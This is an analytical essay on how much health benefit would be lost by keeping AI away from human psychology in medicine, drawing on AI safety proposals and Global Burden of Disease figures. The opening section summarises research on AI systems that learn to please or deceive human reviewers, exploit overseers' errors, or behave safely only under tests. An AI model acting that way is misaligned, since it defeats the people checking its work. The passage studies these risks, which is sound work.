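# How much health benefit would be lost by keeping AI out of psychiatry, neurology and clinical medicine

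## The proposed restriction and what its cost in health means

In AI safety research, a human model is whatever an AI system has learned that lets it predict how people think, feel or act. Today's leading systems have detailed human models because their developers train them on text that people wrote and then reward them for answers that people like. Some safety researchers consider this knowledge a hazard in itself and have proposed building very capable systems with as little of it as possible. Such systems might work on proteins, alloys or theorems, but never on psychology.

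A rule that keeps an AI system from learning about or working on human psychology ("the restriction") is awkward to apply to medicine. Psychiatry deals with how people think and feel, neurology deals with the brain, and doctors in almost any specialty have to consider what patients say, fear and will tolerate. The restriction would therefore close some part of medicine to AI, and patients would go without treatments that AI could have helped to find. The size of the loss depends on which parts of medicine the restriction covers and on what counts as a loss.

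### The case for avoiding human models

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) set out the case in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Ramana Kumar was then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their main worry is about checking a machine's work. Suppose engineers want an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, to design a city's mass transit. They first try it on invented cities. The designs look sensible and come with figures and arguments in their favour, and the engineers have to decide whether to trust them.

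Whether a design that looks good is good depends on what the system knows. If it knows about trains and traffic but nothing about people, the design probably is good, because the system had no way to aim at impressing reviewers. If it also has an accurate picture of what reviewers approve of, part of the design may serve to please them, and they have only their own judgement to detect this. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who drills on past exam papers, whose marks become a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject as they rise. Leaving out models of humans does not remove the problem entirely, because engineers who keep rebuilding a system until its designs pass are also unintentionally selecting for designs that fool them. But this selection happens only between versions of the system, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect its effect to be much weaker.

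Kumar and Garrabrant's other main concern is bugs. Whoever builds the first AGI may well make mistakes in the code, and some mistakes are worse in a system that knows what people care about. Their toy example is a flipped sign that makes a system pursue the opposite of its goal, which would be a nuisance if the goal was solving puzzles well but a catastrophe if it was satisfying human wishes. A faulty system with a good psychological model could also work out which errors its overseers tend to make and how they would react to a lie. The same worry applies directly to medicine, because a system that can predict which words or drugs lift a person's mood has learned something about how to lower it. More speculatively, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might contain something like an agent with its own aims, though they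 think human modelling makes this second problem only slightly more likely.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a related argument about regulation. If an independent testing institute kept precise models of humans to itself, it could run simulated safety tests that developers could not prepare for. Developers who had the same models could build systems that behave safely only in the tests.

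Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties with avoiding human models. A system without them is hard to use well, because someone has to turn vague human wishes into exact, human-independent tasks, and people who write such specifications habitually leave out things they care about. The tasks themselves can also carry information about people. A transit system is designed for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever composed it. Systems that model humans may also perform better. Kumar and Garrabrant do not call their arguments decisive, but they conclude that developers should model humans very well or not at all, and should choose early.

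The safety researcher Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a training scheme in 2020 under the name STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internal workings) to confirm that it represented nothing outside that sandbox. Hubinger saw gaps in the scheme, since a confined model might still design unconfined ones, and a system that cannot consider people cannot help make later systems safe for them. Hubinger was more hopeful about the scheme's usefulness, because solving purely technical problems such as protein folding might lead to cures for major illnesses. Health benefits are thus part of the case for STEM AI, so it is important to know how many of them would remain under the restriction.

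### Narrow AI in 2025 and 2026

Few of the researchers now working on safer AI designs propose keeping AI ignorant of human minds as such. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals, and that removing any one should avert most ways of losing control. A narrow system, trained on a limited dataset for one medical or scientific job, has restricted intelligence, and they think people might operate such systems safely even as agents, though several of them could collude.

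Their own design, Scientist AI, has knowledge but no goals. It only estimates how probable statements are. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the work, says this knowledge includes knowledge of people. In *Introducing LawZero*, which announced the nonprofit that is building the system, he describes an AI "trained like a psychologist", able to study a sociopath without acting like one. This is nearly the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant recommended. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to give such a predictor hidden goals, and lists medicine among the fields where the predictor should speed up research. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on top of the predictor. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*,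 published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a monitor for other AI systems. Nobody knows yet whether the design works. If it does, psychiatry need not be off limits at all, and the restriction would sacrifice health benefits for safety that could be achieved with less loss.

Advocates of "tool AI" propose a different restriction. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues against building any system that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent, but favours almost everything short of that. Aguirre expects us to lose "surprisingly little", because biologists and medical researchers with powerful tools would still make enormous gains. His argument does not rule out a narrow tool for psychiatrists. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*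 (2025) is much more pessimistic. MIRI thinks that most ways of building powerful biomedical AI, at or above human level, would end in human extinction, although it can imagine research systems weak and narrow enough to be safe. On that view, removing psychology from the training of a very capable system would not add nearly enough safety to justify the lost treatments.

It is also unclear whether anyone could enforce the restriction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, as an example of a system that is highly competent in one domain and easy to control. For general models, the options are to filter the training data or to suppress knowledge after training ("machine unlearning"). The document cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times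 more resistant to relearning that material than methods applied after training did. It also notes that no one understands which kinds of capability filtering works for, and that unlearning sacrifices some good uses and remains hard to make robust. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, likewise calls the complete removal of a capability "elusive technically" and warns that it may impair beneficial uses too much. Knowledge of human psychology is probably harder to remove than knowledge of biological hazards, because recipes for pathogens appear in a fairly small set of documents, whereas nearly everything people write, including medical papers, contains evidence about people. A system that complied with the restriction would probably have to be of a different kind from today's chatbots, trained on molecules, images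 and measurements.

### Three lines through medicine

None of these proposals settles which parts of medicine count as human psychology. Three answers cover the plausible range, each broader than the last.

The narrow exclusion bars AI from psychiatry only. AI could not, for example, design a trial of an antidepressant. That work clearly involves human modelling, because the designers measure success largely by what patients report about their mood and have to anticipate how hope and expectation will affect those reports in the placebo group.

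The middle exclusion also covers neurology, including the search for a drug target in Parkinson's disease. The case for forbidding this search is weaker. Researchers need to find which protein to block or boost to keep certain brain cells alive, and an AI system could do much of that work without learning anything about how people behave. But those cells make dopamine, which is involved in motivation as well as movement, and a cautious regulator might not want to judge case by case where the study of neurons starts to become the prediction of behavior.

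The broad exclusion also covers clinical medicine, which here means all work with patients (trials, diagnosis and treatment) and the records it produces. An AI system could not read patient records to choose a heart drug, for example, because the records contain doctors' notes on what patients said, whether they took their pills and why they stopped. AI could still be used only for laboratory biology and chemistry outside the brain.

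### Measuring health in DALYs

Comparing the loss of an antidepressant with the loss of a heart drug requires a common unit, usually the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, injury or early death. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) uses DALYs to estimate losses by cause, country and year. A DALY total is the sum of years of life lost (YLL) and years lived with disability (YLD). YLL measure the gap between the age at which someone dies and the age they would be expected to reach based on a reference life table. YLD measure time spent ill, multiplied by a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death).

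A person who lives for ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 and then dies five years early loses 7 DALYs, of which 2 are YLD from the illness (10 × 0.2) and 5 are YLL from the early death. A treatment that completely relieved the symptoms but did not delay the death would avert 2 of the 7. This split matters for the restriction because many mental disorders cause most of their recorded health loss through disability, whereas cancers and heart disease cause most of theirs through death.

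The share forgone is the health benefit lost through the restriction, divided by the benefit unrestricted AI would bring. Benefit is measured against a world without AI. If unrestricted AI would avert 100 million DALYs and restricted AI 80 million, the share forgone is a fifth. No one appears to have published a direct estimate of this share for any of the three exclusions, so any figure has to come from indirect evidence and assumptions.

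### From a disease's burden to AI's part in removing it

The burden of a disease, the part of that burden that research could remove, and the part of that removal that depends on AI can differ a great deal. The restriction would forgo only the third, which is not the same as the fraction of all DALYs that the excluded diseases cause.

Suppose a disease causes 10 million DALYs a year. Better knowledge or treatment could prevent 6 million of these, the avertable burden, but no discovery would prevent the rest. Human researchers with ordinary tools would prevent 4 million of the 6 million within the period of interest, so the other 2 million depend on AI. If AI is barred from work on the disease, the loss is therefore at most 2 million DALYs a year. It may be smaller, because permitted work can still produce some of the benefit, for example through a laboratory method that AI developed for another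 organ. The share of the achievable benefit that a field still gets this way is its retained fraction. If that fraction is one quarter, the loss falls to 1.5 million.

How much of the removal depends on AI is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that AlphaFold had decades of structural biologists' data to learn from, while much of the data a cancer researcher needs does not exist yet and accumulates only as fast as patients age. Emilia Javorsky, the guest in Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, also disputes the promise of a cure from superintelligence, though Javorsky believes AI can do a great deal for medicine. These doubts lower the estimated benefit of AI, but they need not change the share forgone. If slow data holds back cancer and depression equally, the loss and the total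 benefit shrink by the same proportion.

The ratio changes if AI helps some fields more than others. Transformer says AI is best at solving molecular problems, and notes that a few diseases, such as sickle cell anaemia, are caused by a single molecular fault. Common psychiatric disorders are not known to have such a cause, which is a reason to expect psychiatry's share of the AI benefit to be smaller than its share of the burden. Its share of the benefit could instead be larger if AI proves good at delivering talking therapies, which don't require new drugs.

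### Benefit lost and benefit delayed

If AI were banned from psychiatry, researchers would continue without it, but more slowly, and would presumably reach some of the same treatments later. Keep The Future Human also describes the harm to health from forgoing AGI as a delay. Aguirre calls slower cures "a real cost", but argues that humanity can wait until it knows how to build stronger systems safely, and that almost everyone will still be there to benefit. However, people who die in the meantime will never benefit, and those who spend those years ill will not get them back.

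If a treatment is delayed, the share of its benefit lost also depends on the period counted. Suppose unrestricted AI would deliver a treatment today that averts a million DALYs a year, and the restriction delays it by ten years. The loss stays at 10 million DALYs, which is the whole benefit over the first ten years, half over twenty and a fifth over fifty. If a treatment never arrives without AI, all of its benefit is lost over any period. So a temporary restriction, lifted once researchers can verify what a system does with its knowledge of people, could forgo only a small share of the long-run benefit but deprive people who are ill now of nearly everything AI might have done for them.

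## How much of the world's disease burden is mental or neurological

Any estimate of the lost health benefit starts with the burden of the diseases that AI would be kept from working on. Mental disorders alone cause about 6% of the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) lost worldwide. Adding neurological diseases, addiction, suicide and stroke brings the figure to 18% or 19%. Published totals range from about 5% to 24%. Nearly all of them use Global Burden of Disease (GBD) data, so most of the spread comes from differences in which diseases are counted.

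### How GBD researchers count

For each disease, GBD researchers estimate how many people have it, split them by severity, and multiply the number in each group by its disability weight. In 2023 about 236 million people had major depression, which caused 47.5 million DALYs, or a fifth of a healthy year per person. Schizophrenia affected only 26.9 million people, but they each lost about 0.63 of a healthy year, three times as much. When someone has two illnesses, the researchers multiply the fractions of full health that each one leaves. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 leave 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of full health, so the combined loss is 0.44, rather than the 0.5 that adding the weights would give.

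Researchers count deaths differently, assigning each one to a single underlying cause. All the years of life lost (YLL) count toward that cause. If a woman with long-standing depression dies of a heart attack, her death adds to the YLL for heart disease but not for depression. If researchers counted her death under both illnesses, the causes would add up to more than the total loss of health, and a disease's share of that total would be meaningless.

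But the rule works poorly for mental disorders, because GBD almost never treats them as the underlying cause of a death. Of the twelve disorders in its mental category, only anorexia nervosa is counted as an underlying cause. It accounted for an estimated 237 deaths in 2023, a year in which 1.17 billion people had a mental disorder.

### The figures for 2023

According to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), the main report of GBD 2023, the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, 1.81 billion to early death and 990 million to disability. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (Santomauro, Miller and colleagues, 2026) attributes 171 million DALYs to mental disorders (95% uncertainty interval 127 to 228 million), or 6.1% of the total (4.8% to 7.6%). Almost none of this burden comes from deaths,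 so mental disorders make up a much larger share of years lived with disability. That share is 17.3%, the largest of any of GBD's 22 broad groups of causes.

Anxiety disorders (55.4 million DALYs) and major depression (47.5 million) make up 60% of the mental disorder total. Schizophrenia is third, with 17.0 million. The remainder includes bipolar disorder, long-lasting mild depression, eating disorders, conduct disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). GBD's mental category also includes autism and intellectual disability of unknown cause, which a regulator might not consider psychiatric. Together these two account for 13.5 million DALYs, so excluding them would lower the mental share of the world total by only half a percentage point.

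The data behind these numbers are sparse in places. The researchers had no surveys of mental disorders for 75 countries and territories, most of them poor or middle-income, and used a model instead. They divided patients into mild, moderate and severe cases using a small number of surveys, mostly from rich countries, and applied the same split everywhere. The uncertainty interval probably does not capture all the error this could introduce.

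The mental share has doubled since 1990, when it was 3.0%. The world's total DALYs hardly changed over that period, because falling losses from infections and childbirth offset the growth and ageing of the population. DALYs from mental disorders rose by 105%. Their rate rose by 29% even after adjustment for population growth and age, mostly because of anxiety and depression. Some of the increase may come from people being more willing to report symptoms, and most of the recent surveys that found it took place in high-income countries. If the increase is real and continues, mental disorders will make up a larger share of the burden by the time AI-designed treatments arrive.

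### Adding the neighbouring diseases

GBD's mental and neurological categories are narrower than the fields of psychiatry and neurology. GBD counts suicide under injuries, groups stroke with heart disease, and lists alcohol and drug use disorders separately. The table below adds these causes to the mental total one at a time. The first five rows use GBD 2023 counts, and the last four are rougher estimates.

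| Cause added | DALYs (millions) | Running total (millions) | Share of all DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 171 | 171 | 6.1% |
| Headache disorders | 45.5 | 217 | 7.7% |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 39.8 | 256 | 9.2% |
| Self-harm, including suicide | 35.2 | 292 | 10.4% |
| Stroke | 157 | 449 | 16.0% |
| Alcohol and drug use disorders | about 32 | 481 | 17.2% |
| Epilepsy | about 12 | 493 | 17.6% |
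| Parkinson's disease | about 8 | 501 | 17.9% |
| Other neurological disorders | at most 29 | at most 530 | at most 18.9% |

The DALY totals for substance use and Parkinson's disease are estimates calculated from published rates. *Global substance use disorders burden from 1990 to 2021* reports 393 DALYs per 100,000 people for 2021, split almost equally between alcohol and drugs. It also reports that 163 million people had these disorders, or 1,982 per 100,000. At the same ratio of count to rate, 393 per 100,000 is about 32 million DALYs. The Parkinson's estimate uses the same method with the GBD 2023 figures in the review *Parkinson's Disease*, which are 11.67 million patients (128.5 per 100,000) and 88.6 DALYs per 100,000.

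For epilepsy and the remaining neurological disorders, the table applies rates from one rich country, Norway, to the world's eight billion people. The rates come from *The burden of brain disorders in Norway* (Stovner, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026), which used GBD 2023 data to count every brain disorder. Epilepsy accounted for 145 DALYs per 100,000 people, which would make nearly 12 million worldwide. The true figure is probably higher, since many people with epilepsy in poor countries go without treatment. Multiple sclerosis, motor neuron disease and a residual group of nerve and muscle disorders together accounted for 368 DALYs per 100,000, which would make 29 million worldwide. That figure is an upper limit, because multiple sclerosis is unusually common in northern Europe and Norway's population is older than the world's.

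The uncertainty about dementia matters more than any of these rough figures. The interval for dementia runs from 18 to 81 million DALYs, and that 63 million difference is larger than the last three rows of the table combined.

Part of the burden in each row could also be reduced without new discoveries. For example, some headaches come from taking too many painkillers. Migraine causes about nine-tenths of the headache burden, according to *Global, regional, and national burden of headache disorders, 1990-2023* (2025), and painkiller overuse accounts for 22.6% of migraine disability in men and 14.1% in women. It also accounts for more than half of the disability from tension-type headache. Public education about painkillers could prevent much of this disability.

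The narrow exclusion covers conditions that account for 6.1% of all DALYs if psychiatry means GBD's mental disorders, and 8.5% if it also includes addiction and self-harm. The middle exclusion adds neurology, which raises the share to 12% or 13% without stroke and 18% or 19% with it. The broad exclusion has no comparable figure, because work with patients can involve any disease.

Stroke alone therefore adds more to the middle figure than all the other neurological diseases in the table combined. Neurologists treat it, and the latest edition of the World Health Organization's disease classification lists it as a disease of the nervous system. But a stroke begins in a blood vessel, and about nine-tenths of its 157 million DALYs are years lost to early death. The other 16.7 million come from living with the damage. Research on blood pressure and arteries can prevent many of those deaths, and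 a rule about brains need not forbid it. A regulator who wanted to limit the harm to health should exempt stroke prevention from the middle exclusion.

### Why some totals are much larger

*Global, regional, and national burden of disorders affecting the nervous system, 1990–2021* (Steinmetz, Vos and colleagues, 2024) estimates that nervous-system conditions caused 443 million DALYs in 2021, with an interval of 378 to 521 million. That equals about 16% of the 2023 world total, and it excludes depression and anxiety. By this count, nervous-system conditions are the world's leading cause of ill health and affect 3.4 billion people, 43% of the world's population.

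The number is so large because the researchers counted damage to the brain and nerves from any disease, including those that GBD normally files elsewhere. Stroke is the biggest item, followed by neonatal encephalopathy, which is brain injury around the time of birth. The 37 conditions also include meningitis, brain cancer, nerve damage from diabetes, the neurological effects of premature birth, and cognitive impairment after COVID-19. When a disease also had other effects, the researchers counted only the disability caused by damage to the nervous system.

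Neurodevelopmental disorders and childhood conditions make up 80 million of the 443 million nervous-system DALYs, or 18%, and about 3% of DALYs from all causes worldwide. Medical Xpress (2024) mistakenly described the 18% as a share of all DALYs in 2021.

The 443 million can't be added to the 171 million for mental disorders, since both include autism. Only part of the 443 million is burden that the middle exclusion closes to AI. Subtracting stroke and the neurological diseases in the table above leaves between 150 and 180 million DALYs, most of which belong to newborn care, infectious disease, diabetes or cancer. Better care during labour prevents brain injury in babies, and better control of blood sugar prevents diabetic nerve damage, and neither requires an AI system to study how the brain produces thought.

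MIMS's *Brain disorders account for >15 percent of global health loss* reported an analysis from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), the University of Washington centre that coordinates GBD. The analysis attributed 406 million DALYs in 2021 to brain conditions, 402 million to cardiovascular disease and 206 million to cancer. The small difference between the first two means little, because stroke could reasonably be counted in either group and is large enough to change which total is higher.

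The McKinsey Health Institute, part of the consultancy, gave a higher share, 24%, in its 2025 projection, although its figure for a narrower group of conditions is about 10%. The 24% figure is close to the most that even a broad definition would give. Adding mental disorders, addiction and self-harm to the 443 million nervous-system DALYs, and counting autism, ADHD and intellectual disability only once, gives about 664 million, or 24% of the 2023 total, though the institute may have calculated its figure differently. The 10% figure is close to the table's running total just before stroke is added.

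### The dispute over mental illness

The disagreements so far concern where neurology ends. A separate dispute concerns whether GBD undercounts mental illness itself. Vigo, Thornicroft and Atun (2016), in *Estimating the true global burden of mental illness*, argued that it does so by almost half. Working with GBD 2013 data, they put the share at 13.0% of DALYs instead of 7.1%. (The lower figure is above today's 6.1% partly because GBD then still counted addiction as mental.)

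They reached that estimate by reclassifying several conditions as mental. They moved dementia, epilepsy, migraine and tension-type headache from neurology, suicide and other self-harm from injuries, and a third of the burden of certain painful conditions from musculoskeletal diseases. They also objected that GBD left out personality disorders and early deaths among people with mental illness. Moving the neurological conditions doesn't affect the middle exclusion, which covers dementia however it is classified. It does affect the narrow exclusion, but few people would expect a ban on AI in psychiatry to cover epilepsy or migraine. The other reassignments need to be considered separately.

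**Suicide.** GBD treats self-harm as the underlying cause of these deaths, whatever led to it, just as it treats a car crash as the cause of a road death. Vigo and his co-authors attributed all suicides to mental illness. Harvey Whiteford and colleagues, who worked on GBD's estimates for mental disorders, fairly objected that some people who kill themselves have no mental disorder. But the effect of the restriction depends on who would do the research that prevents suicide. That work requires close attention to what people feel and intend, and probably no medical work depends more on a human model. Most of the 35 million DALYs therefore belong in the narrow exclusion, even when the person had no diagnosis. Moving them is consistent with GBD's rule as long as they are also removed from the injuries group.

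**Chronic pain.** Many people have severe back or neck pain for which doctors find no physical cause, and in some of them the pain is part of a psychiatric condition. Low back pain caused 70.4 million DALYs in 2023, so counting a third of it as psychiatric would add about 23 million, or 0.8% of the world total. The double-counting rule allows this, because disability can be divided between causes more easily than a death can. The choice of a third is a judgement, and later researchers have tried proportions from a sixth to a half. The evidence for the proportion is weak, because pain without a visible cause in the spine may still have a physical cause that nobody has found yet.

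**Personality disorders.** The complaint that GBD omits personality disorders is much weaker now. GBD 2023 has a residual category for them in people who have no other mental or substance use disorder, with 128 million cases and 9.5 million DALYs. People who also have depression or an addiction are counted only under that illness, so some burden is still missing. Santomauro and colleagues plan to give personality disorders a full category in the next round, but this is unlikely to change the total by more than a fraction of a percentage point.

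**Early death** is the largest adjustment and the hardest to judge. *Mortality in mental disorders and global disease burden implications* (Walker, McGee and Druss, 2015) pooled studies from 29 countries and found that people with mental disorders died at 2.2 times the rate of people without them. About two-thirds of their deaths came from illnesses such as heart disease, and fewer than a fifth from suicide, accidents and other unnatural causes.

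A standard formula turns such a ratio into a share of all deaths. If a fraction *p* of the population has a disorder and its members die at *R* times the usual rate, the fraction of deaths attributable to the disorder is

*p*(*R* − 1) / [1 + *p*(*R* − 1)].

With *p* at 14%, roughly today's prevalence, and *R* at 2.2, the share of deaths attributable to mental disorders is 0.168 / 1.168, or about 14%. Walker and co-authors estimated 8 million such deaths in 2012. GBD's count for 2023 is 237 deaths.

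The formula assumes that the disorder causes the extra deaths. Some surely have other causes, such as poverty, which makes people both depressed and physically ill. The studies also come overwhelmingly from rich countries, and only two of the 203 in the review are from Africa.

Even if the causal assumption holds, GBD's reason for the one-cause rule still applies. A man with schizophrenia who smokes heavily and dies of a heart attack at 55 might have lived longer with better psychiatric treatment, but a better heart drug could also have saved him. AI could still help find that drug under the narrow exclusion, so moving his lost years from cardiology to psychiatry would wrongly imply that AI could not help prevent the loss. GBD's second method suits these cases better. It treats one condition as a risk factor for another and allows the attributed burdens to overlap, so they are not meant to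 be added together. Santomauro and colleagues consider this feasible for mental disorders and call it a priority.

Adding early deaths to the 2016 reassignments produces much larger totals. GBD 2019 officially attributed 125 million DALYs, about 5% of the total, to mental disorders. Including addiction, neurological disorders, chronic pain and self-harm raised this to 321 million. Counting only an estimated fraction of suicides, and adding early deaths from injuries and noncommunicable disease, brought it to 418 million, or 16% of all DALYs (range 12% to 22%). Nearly half of the 418 million comes from addiction and from conditions that GBD classifies as neurological disorders, musculoskeletal disorders or injuries, although the whole figure is sometimes presented as the burden of mental illness.

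Valuing each DALY at one year's GDP per head puts the loss from the 418 million DALYs at $4.7 trillion, compared with $1.4 trillion for the official count. Some health economists use three times that value per DALY, which would triple both sums. Neither sum would appear as a loss in national accounts. The method also values a year of health in Norway at many times a year of health in Malawi, so these sums are a poor guide to how much health the world would give up.

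The best-supported adjustments for psychiatry are to include self-harm and addiction, which brings its share of the world's disease burden to 8.5%. Adding a third of low back pain would raise this to about 9.4%. Early deaths from physical illness are better left in their GBD categories, with a note that psychiatric treatment could also prevent some of them.

### Whether a DALY undercounts misery

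All these corrections still use the DALY. A more basic objection is that the DALY measures how unhealthy the public considers a condition, which may differ from how bad it is to live with. GBD's disability weights come from surveys conducted in nine countries and online. Respondents were shown pairs of people, each described in 35 words or fewer, and chose the healthier one. Most respondents had presumably never had the conditions they were comparing.

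This could make the weights too low for depression relative to physical disabilities. People who imagine going deaf or losing a leg tend to think of the shock, but many people who experience it regain much of their former contentment. People with depression have less to adapt to, because feeling bad is the illness itself. A short description may also fail to convey depression. Santomauro and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions might miss the complexity of symptoms, and that YLD measure lost health but not the wider loss of welfare. YLD also exclude the effects of a person's illness on a spouse or child.

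Wellbeing surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and researchers then look for the circumstances that go with low scores. The economist Richard Layard and colleagues did this with surveys from Britain, the United States and Australia, and found that mental illness explained more of the misery in those countries than physical illness, unemployment or low income did. If that is right, the DALY gives mental illness too little weight.

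However, wellbeing surveys also have problems. Someone who is depressed will probably give a low answer to any question about how life is going, so part of the correlation between depression and low wellbeing comes from the way wellbeing is measured. Surveys also can't measure the wellbeing people lose by dying. To compare depression with a fatal cancer, a researcher has to decide which score on the scale is equivalent to being dead, and the ranking of diseases can depend heavily on that choice.

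There is no agreed rate for converting one measure into the other. If mental disorders were one and a half times as bad as GBD's weights imply, their burden would be 256 million DALYs out of a world total of 2.89 billion, or 8.9%. If they were twice as bad, it would be 342 million out of 2.97 billion, or 11.5%. The DALY probably undercounts misery by enough to matter for the narrow exclusion, but even a doubling would leave almost nine-tenths of the world's burden outside GBD's mental category.

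### Rich and poor countries

Rich and poor countries differ less in their burden of mental disorders than in their health systems. GBD researchers sort countries into five groups by income, education and fertility. After adjustment for age, the most developed group lost 2,184 DALYs per 100,000 people to mental disorders in 2023 and the least developed lost 2,142. The middle group had the lowest rate, at 1,853.

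The share of the total burden differs much more, because poor countries lose so much health to infections, childbirth and diseases of infancy. In 2019 mental disorders caused 3.4% of DALYs in low-income countries and 6.7% in high-income ones. Among regions, the share was lowest in western sub-Saharan Africa, at 2.6%, and highest in Australia and New Zealand, at 9.5%.

Norway shows what the whole range of brain disorders looks like in a rich country.

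| Cause | Share of DALYs, world | Share of DALYs, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| Alcohol and drug use disorders | about 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Dementia | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Headache disorders | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Parkinson's disease | about 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Stroke | 5.6% | 3.4% |

Adding epilepsy, brain cancer and some smaller causes brings Stovner and colleagues' total to 26.6% of all DALYs in Norway, against 18% or 19% for a similar list worldwide. Dementia's share is almost three times as large in Norway as it is globally, because Norwegians live long enough to develop it. Stroke's share is much smaller than it is globally. Its age-adjusted burden in Norway has fallen by 65% since 1990, which Stovner and colleagues credit to improvements in general health and better prevention, treatment and rehabilitation. In Australia, neurological conditions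 account for 8.4% of the total burden in 2024, close to Norway's 9.0%, according to *Burden of disease* by AIHW, the country's official health statistics agency. Dementia alone accounts for 5.7% of the burden among Australian women and 3.4% among men.

The rich-country figure may be the better guide to how much health benefit the restriction would lose. Doctors have known for decades how to prevent most deaths from diarrhoea or measles, but children still die of them for lack of clean water, vaccines and clinics. New knowledge, from AI or elsewhere, would do less to reduce that part of the burden. In the extreme case, if AI helped only with noncommunicable diseases, the relevant total would be 1.80 billion DALYs. Mental disorders cause 9.5% of that total, compared with 6.1% of all DALYs, and everything in the first table except self-harm causes about 26%. The real figure should be lower,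 since AI may well help to produce vaccines and antibiotics too.

A shortage of care also explains part of the mental burden, though. In 2021 only about 9% of people with major depression worldwide received even minimally adequate treatment. Only seven countries managed to treat more than 30%. One of these was the Netherlands, which nonetheless has the highest rate of mental disorder DALYs in the world. Dutch people may simply be more willing to report symptoms. But if the figures are accurate, wider access to existing treatments will not be enough, and psychiatry needs the kind of discovery that AI might speed up. (How much of the burden people could avoid by changing known risk factors is a separate matter, which comes up later with the links between brain and body.)

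### Young and old

The mental share of disease burden varies even more with age than with income. Babies in their first four weeks lost 184 million DALYs in 2023, almost none of them to mental disorders. According to *The global burden of mental and substance use disorders among adolescents*, mental disorders accounted for 15.2% of all DALYs among 10- to 19-year-olds in 2021 and 13.5% among people aged 20 to 24. Alcohol and drug use disorders added 0.8 percentage points in the younger group and 3.2 in the older.

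Mental disorders make up such a large share of teenagers' disease burden partly because teenagers seldom die, but also because the rate of mental disorder DALYs is highest at ages 15 to 19. The rate stays high until about 40 and then declines slowly. Mental disorders account for 7.0% of DALYs among women and girls, compared with 5.3% among men and boys. Before the age of 15, however, boys have the higher burden, because autism, ADHD and conduct disorder are more common among them.

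Among older people, heart disease, cancer and stroke become the leading causes of lost health, and dementia and Parkinson's disease become common. The narrow and middle exclusions would therefore harm different generations. A ban on AI in psychiatry would stop AI from directly addressing about a sixth of the health lost by people aged 10 to 24, not counting suicide. Extending the ban to neurology would add migraine, which affects people of working age, but most of the further loss would fall on older people.

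## What research budgets show

Disease burden measures how much health people lose, but discovery may not be able to reduce some of that loss. Research budgets add some information about what discovery could achieve, because the people who allocate them consider both the harm a disease does and the chance of reducing it. In Britain, according to the UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023), mental health and neurology receive 15.6% of the public and charitable money for research projects, or about 21% of the money that goes to particular diseases. Clinical work on all diseases takes at least a quarter of the public and charitable money. For drug companies, clinical work makes up more than two-thirds of the cost of a new drug.

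### When a budget share equals a share of benefit

Suppose a funder wants only to improve health. It funds the most promising projects in each field first, so each extra pound spent in a field does less good than the one before. If the next pound would do more good in psychiatry than in cardiology, the funder should move money to psychiatry until the next pound would do equal good in both.

Suppose the health benefit from a field is *B* = *aS*^*b*, where *S* is spending, *a* is how promising the field is, and *b* is between 0 and 1, so returns diminish. The next pound buys *bB*/*S* of health benefit. If *b* is the same in every field and the funder has made these returns equal, *B*/*S* must also be the same in every field. A field with 10% of the budget would then produce 10% of the benefit.

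The UK Clinical Research Collaboration, a partnership of the country's main research funders, lists several influences on spending besides disease burden: scientific opportunity, the number and quality of researchers, how tractable the field is, and how much charities can raise for it. Most funders also wait for researchers to propose projects and then choose the best, so a field with few researchers gets little money even if its patients' need is great.

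Politics also affects research budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) reports that the US Congress mostly gives money to the institutes of the NIH, the government's main medical research agency, and lets them choose projects. In its budget for 2015, Congress declined to name a sum for Alzheimer's disease, saying this would set "a dangerous precedent" and could politicise the choice of grants. In the same passage, it told the NIH's ageing institute to spend a significant portion of its increase on Alzheimer's. Congress has specified sums for particular purposes more often since then.

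Some budgets depend on decisions made many years earlier. *Establishing a baseline* (Mesa, 2025) reports that the BRAIN Initiative, an NIH programme that develops tools for studying the brain, had about $680 million in 2023 and $321 million in 2025. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, had fixed part of the programme's funding in advance. Funding from the Act fell from $450 million to $91 million over the same period. This accounts for the whole drop, so the drop had little to do with the prospects of neuroscience.

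A field can also have a large budget because its work is expensive. A trial with thousands of patients costs far more than most laboratory experiments, but it doesn't necessarily do more good. Current budgets also reflect what people can do with today's tools. If AI speeds up chemistry more than patient recruitment, its benefits will be distributed across fields differently from research spending.

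### British spending by disease

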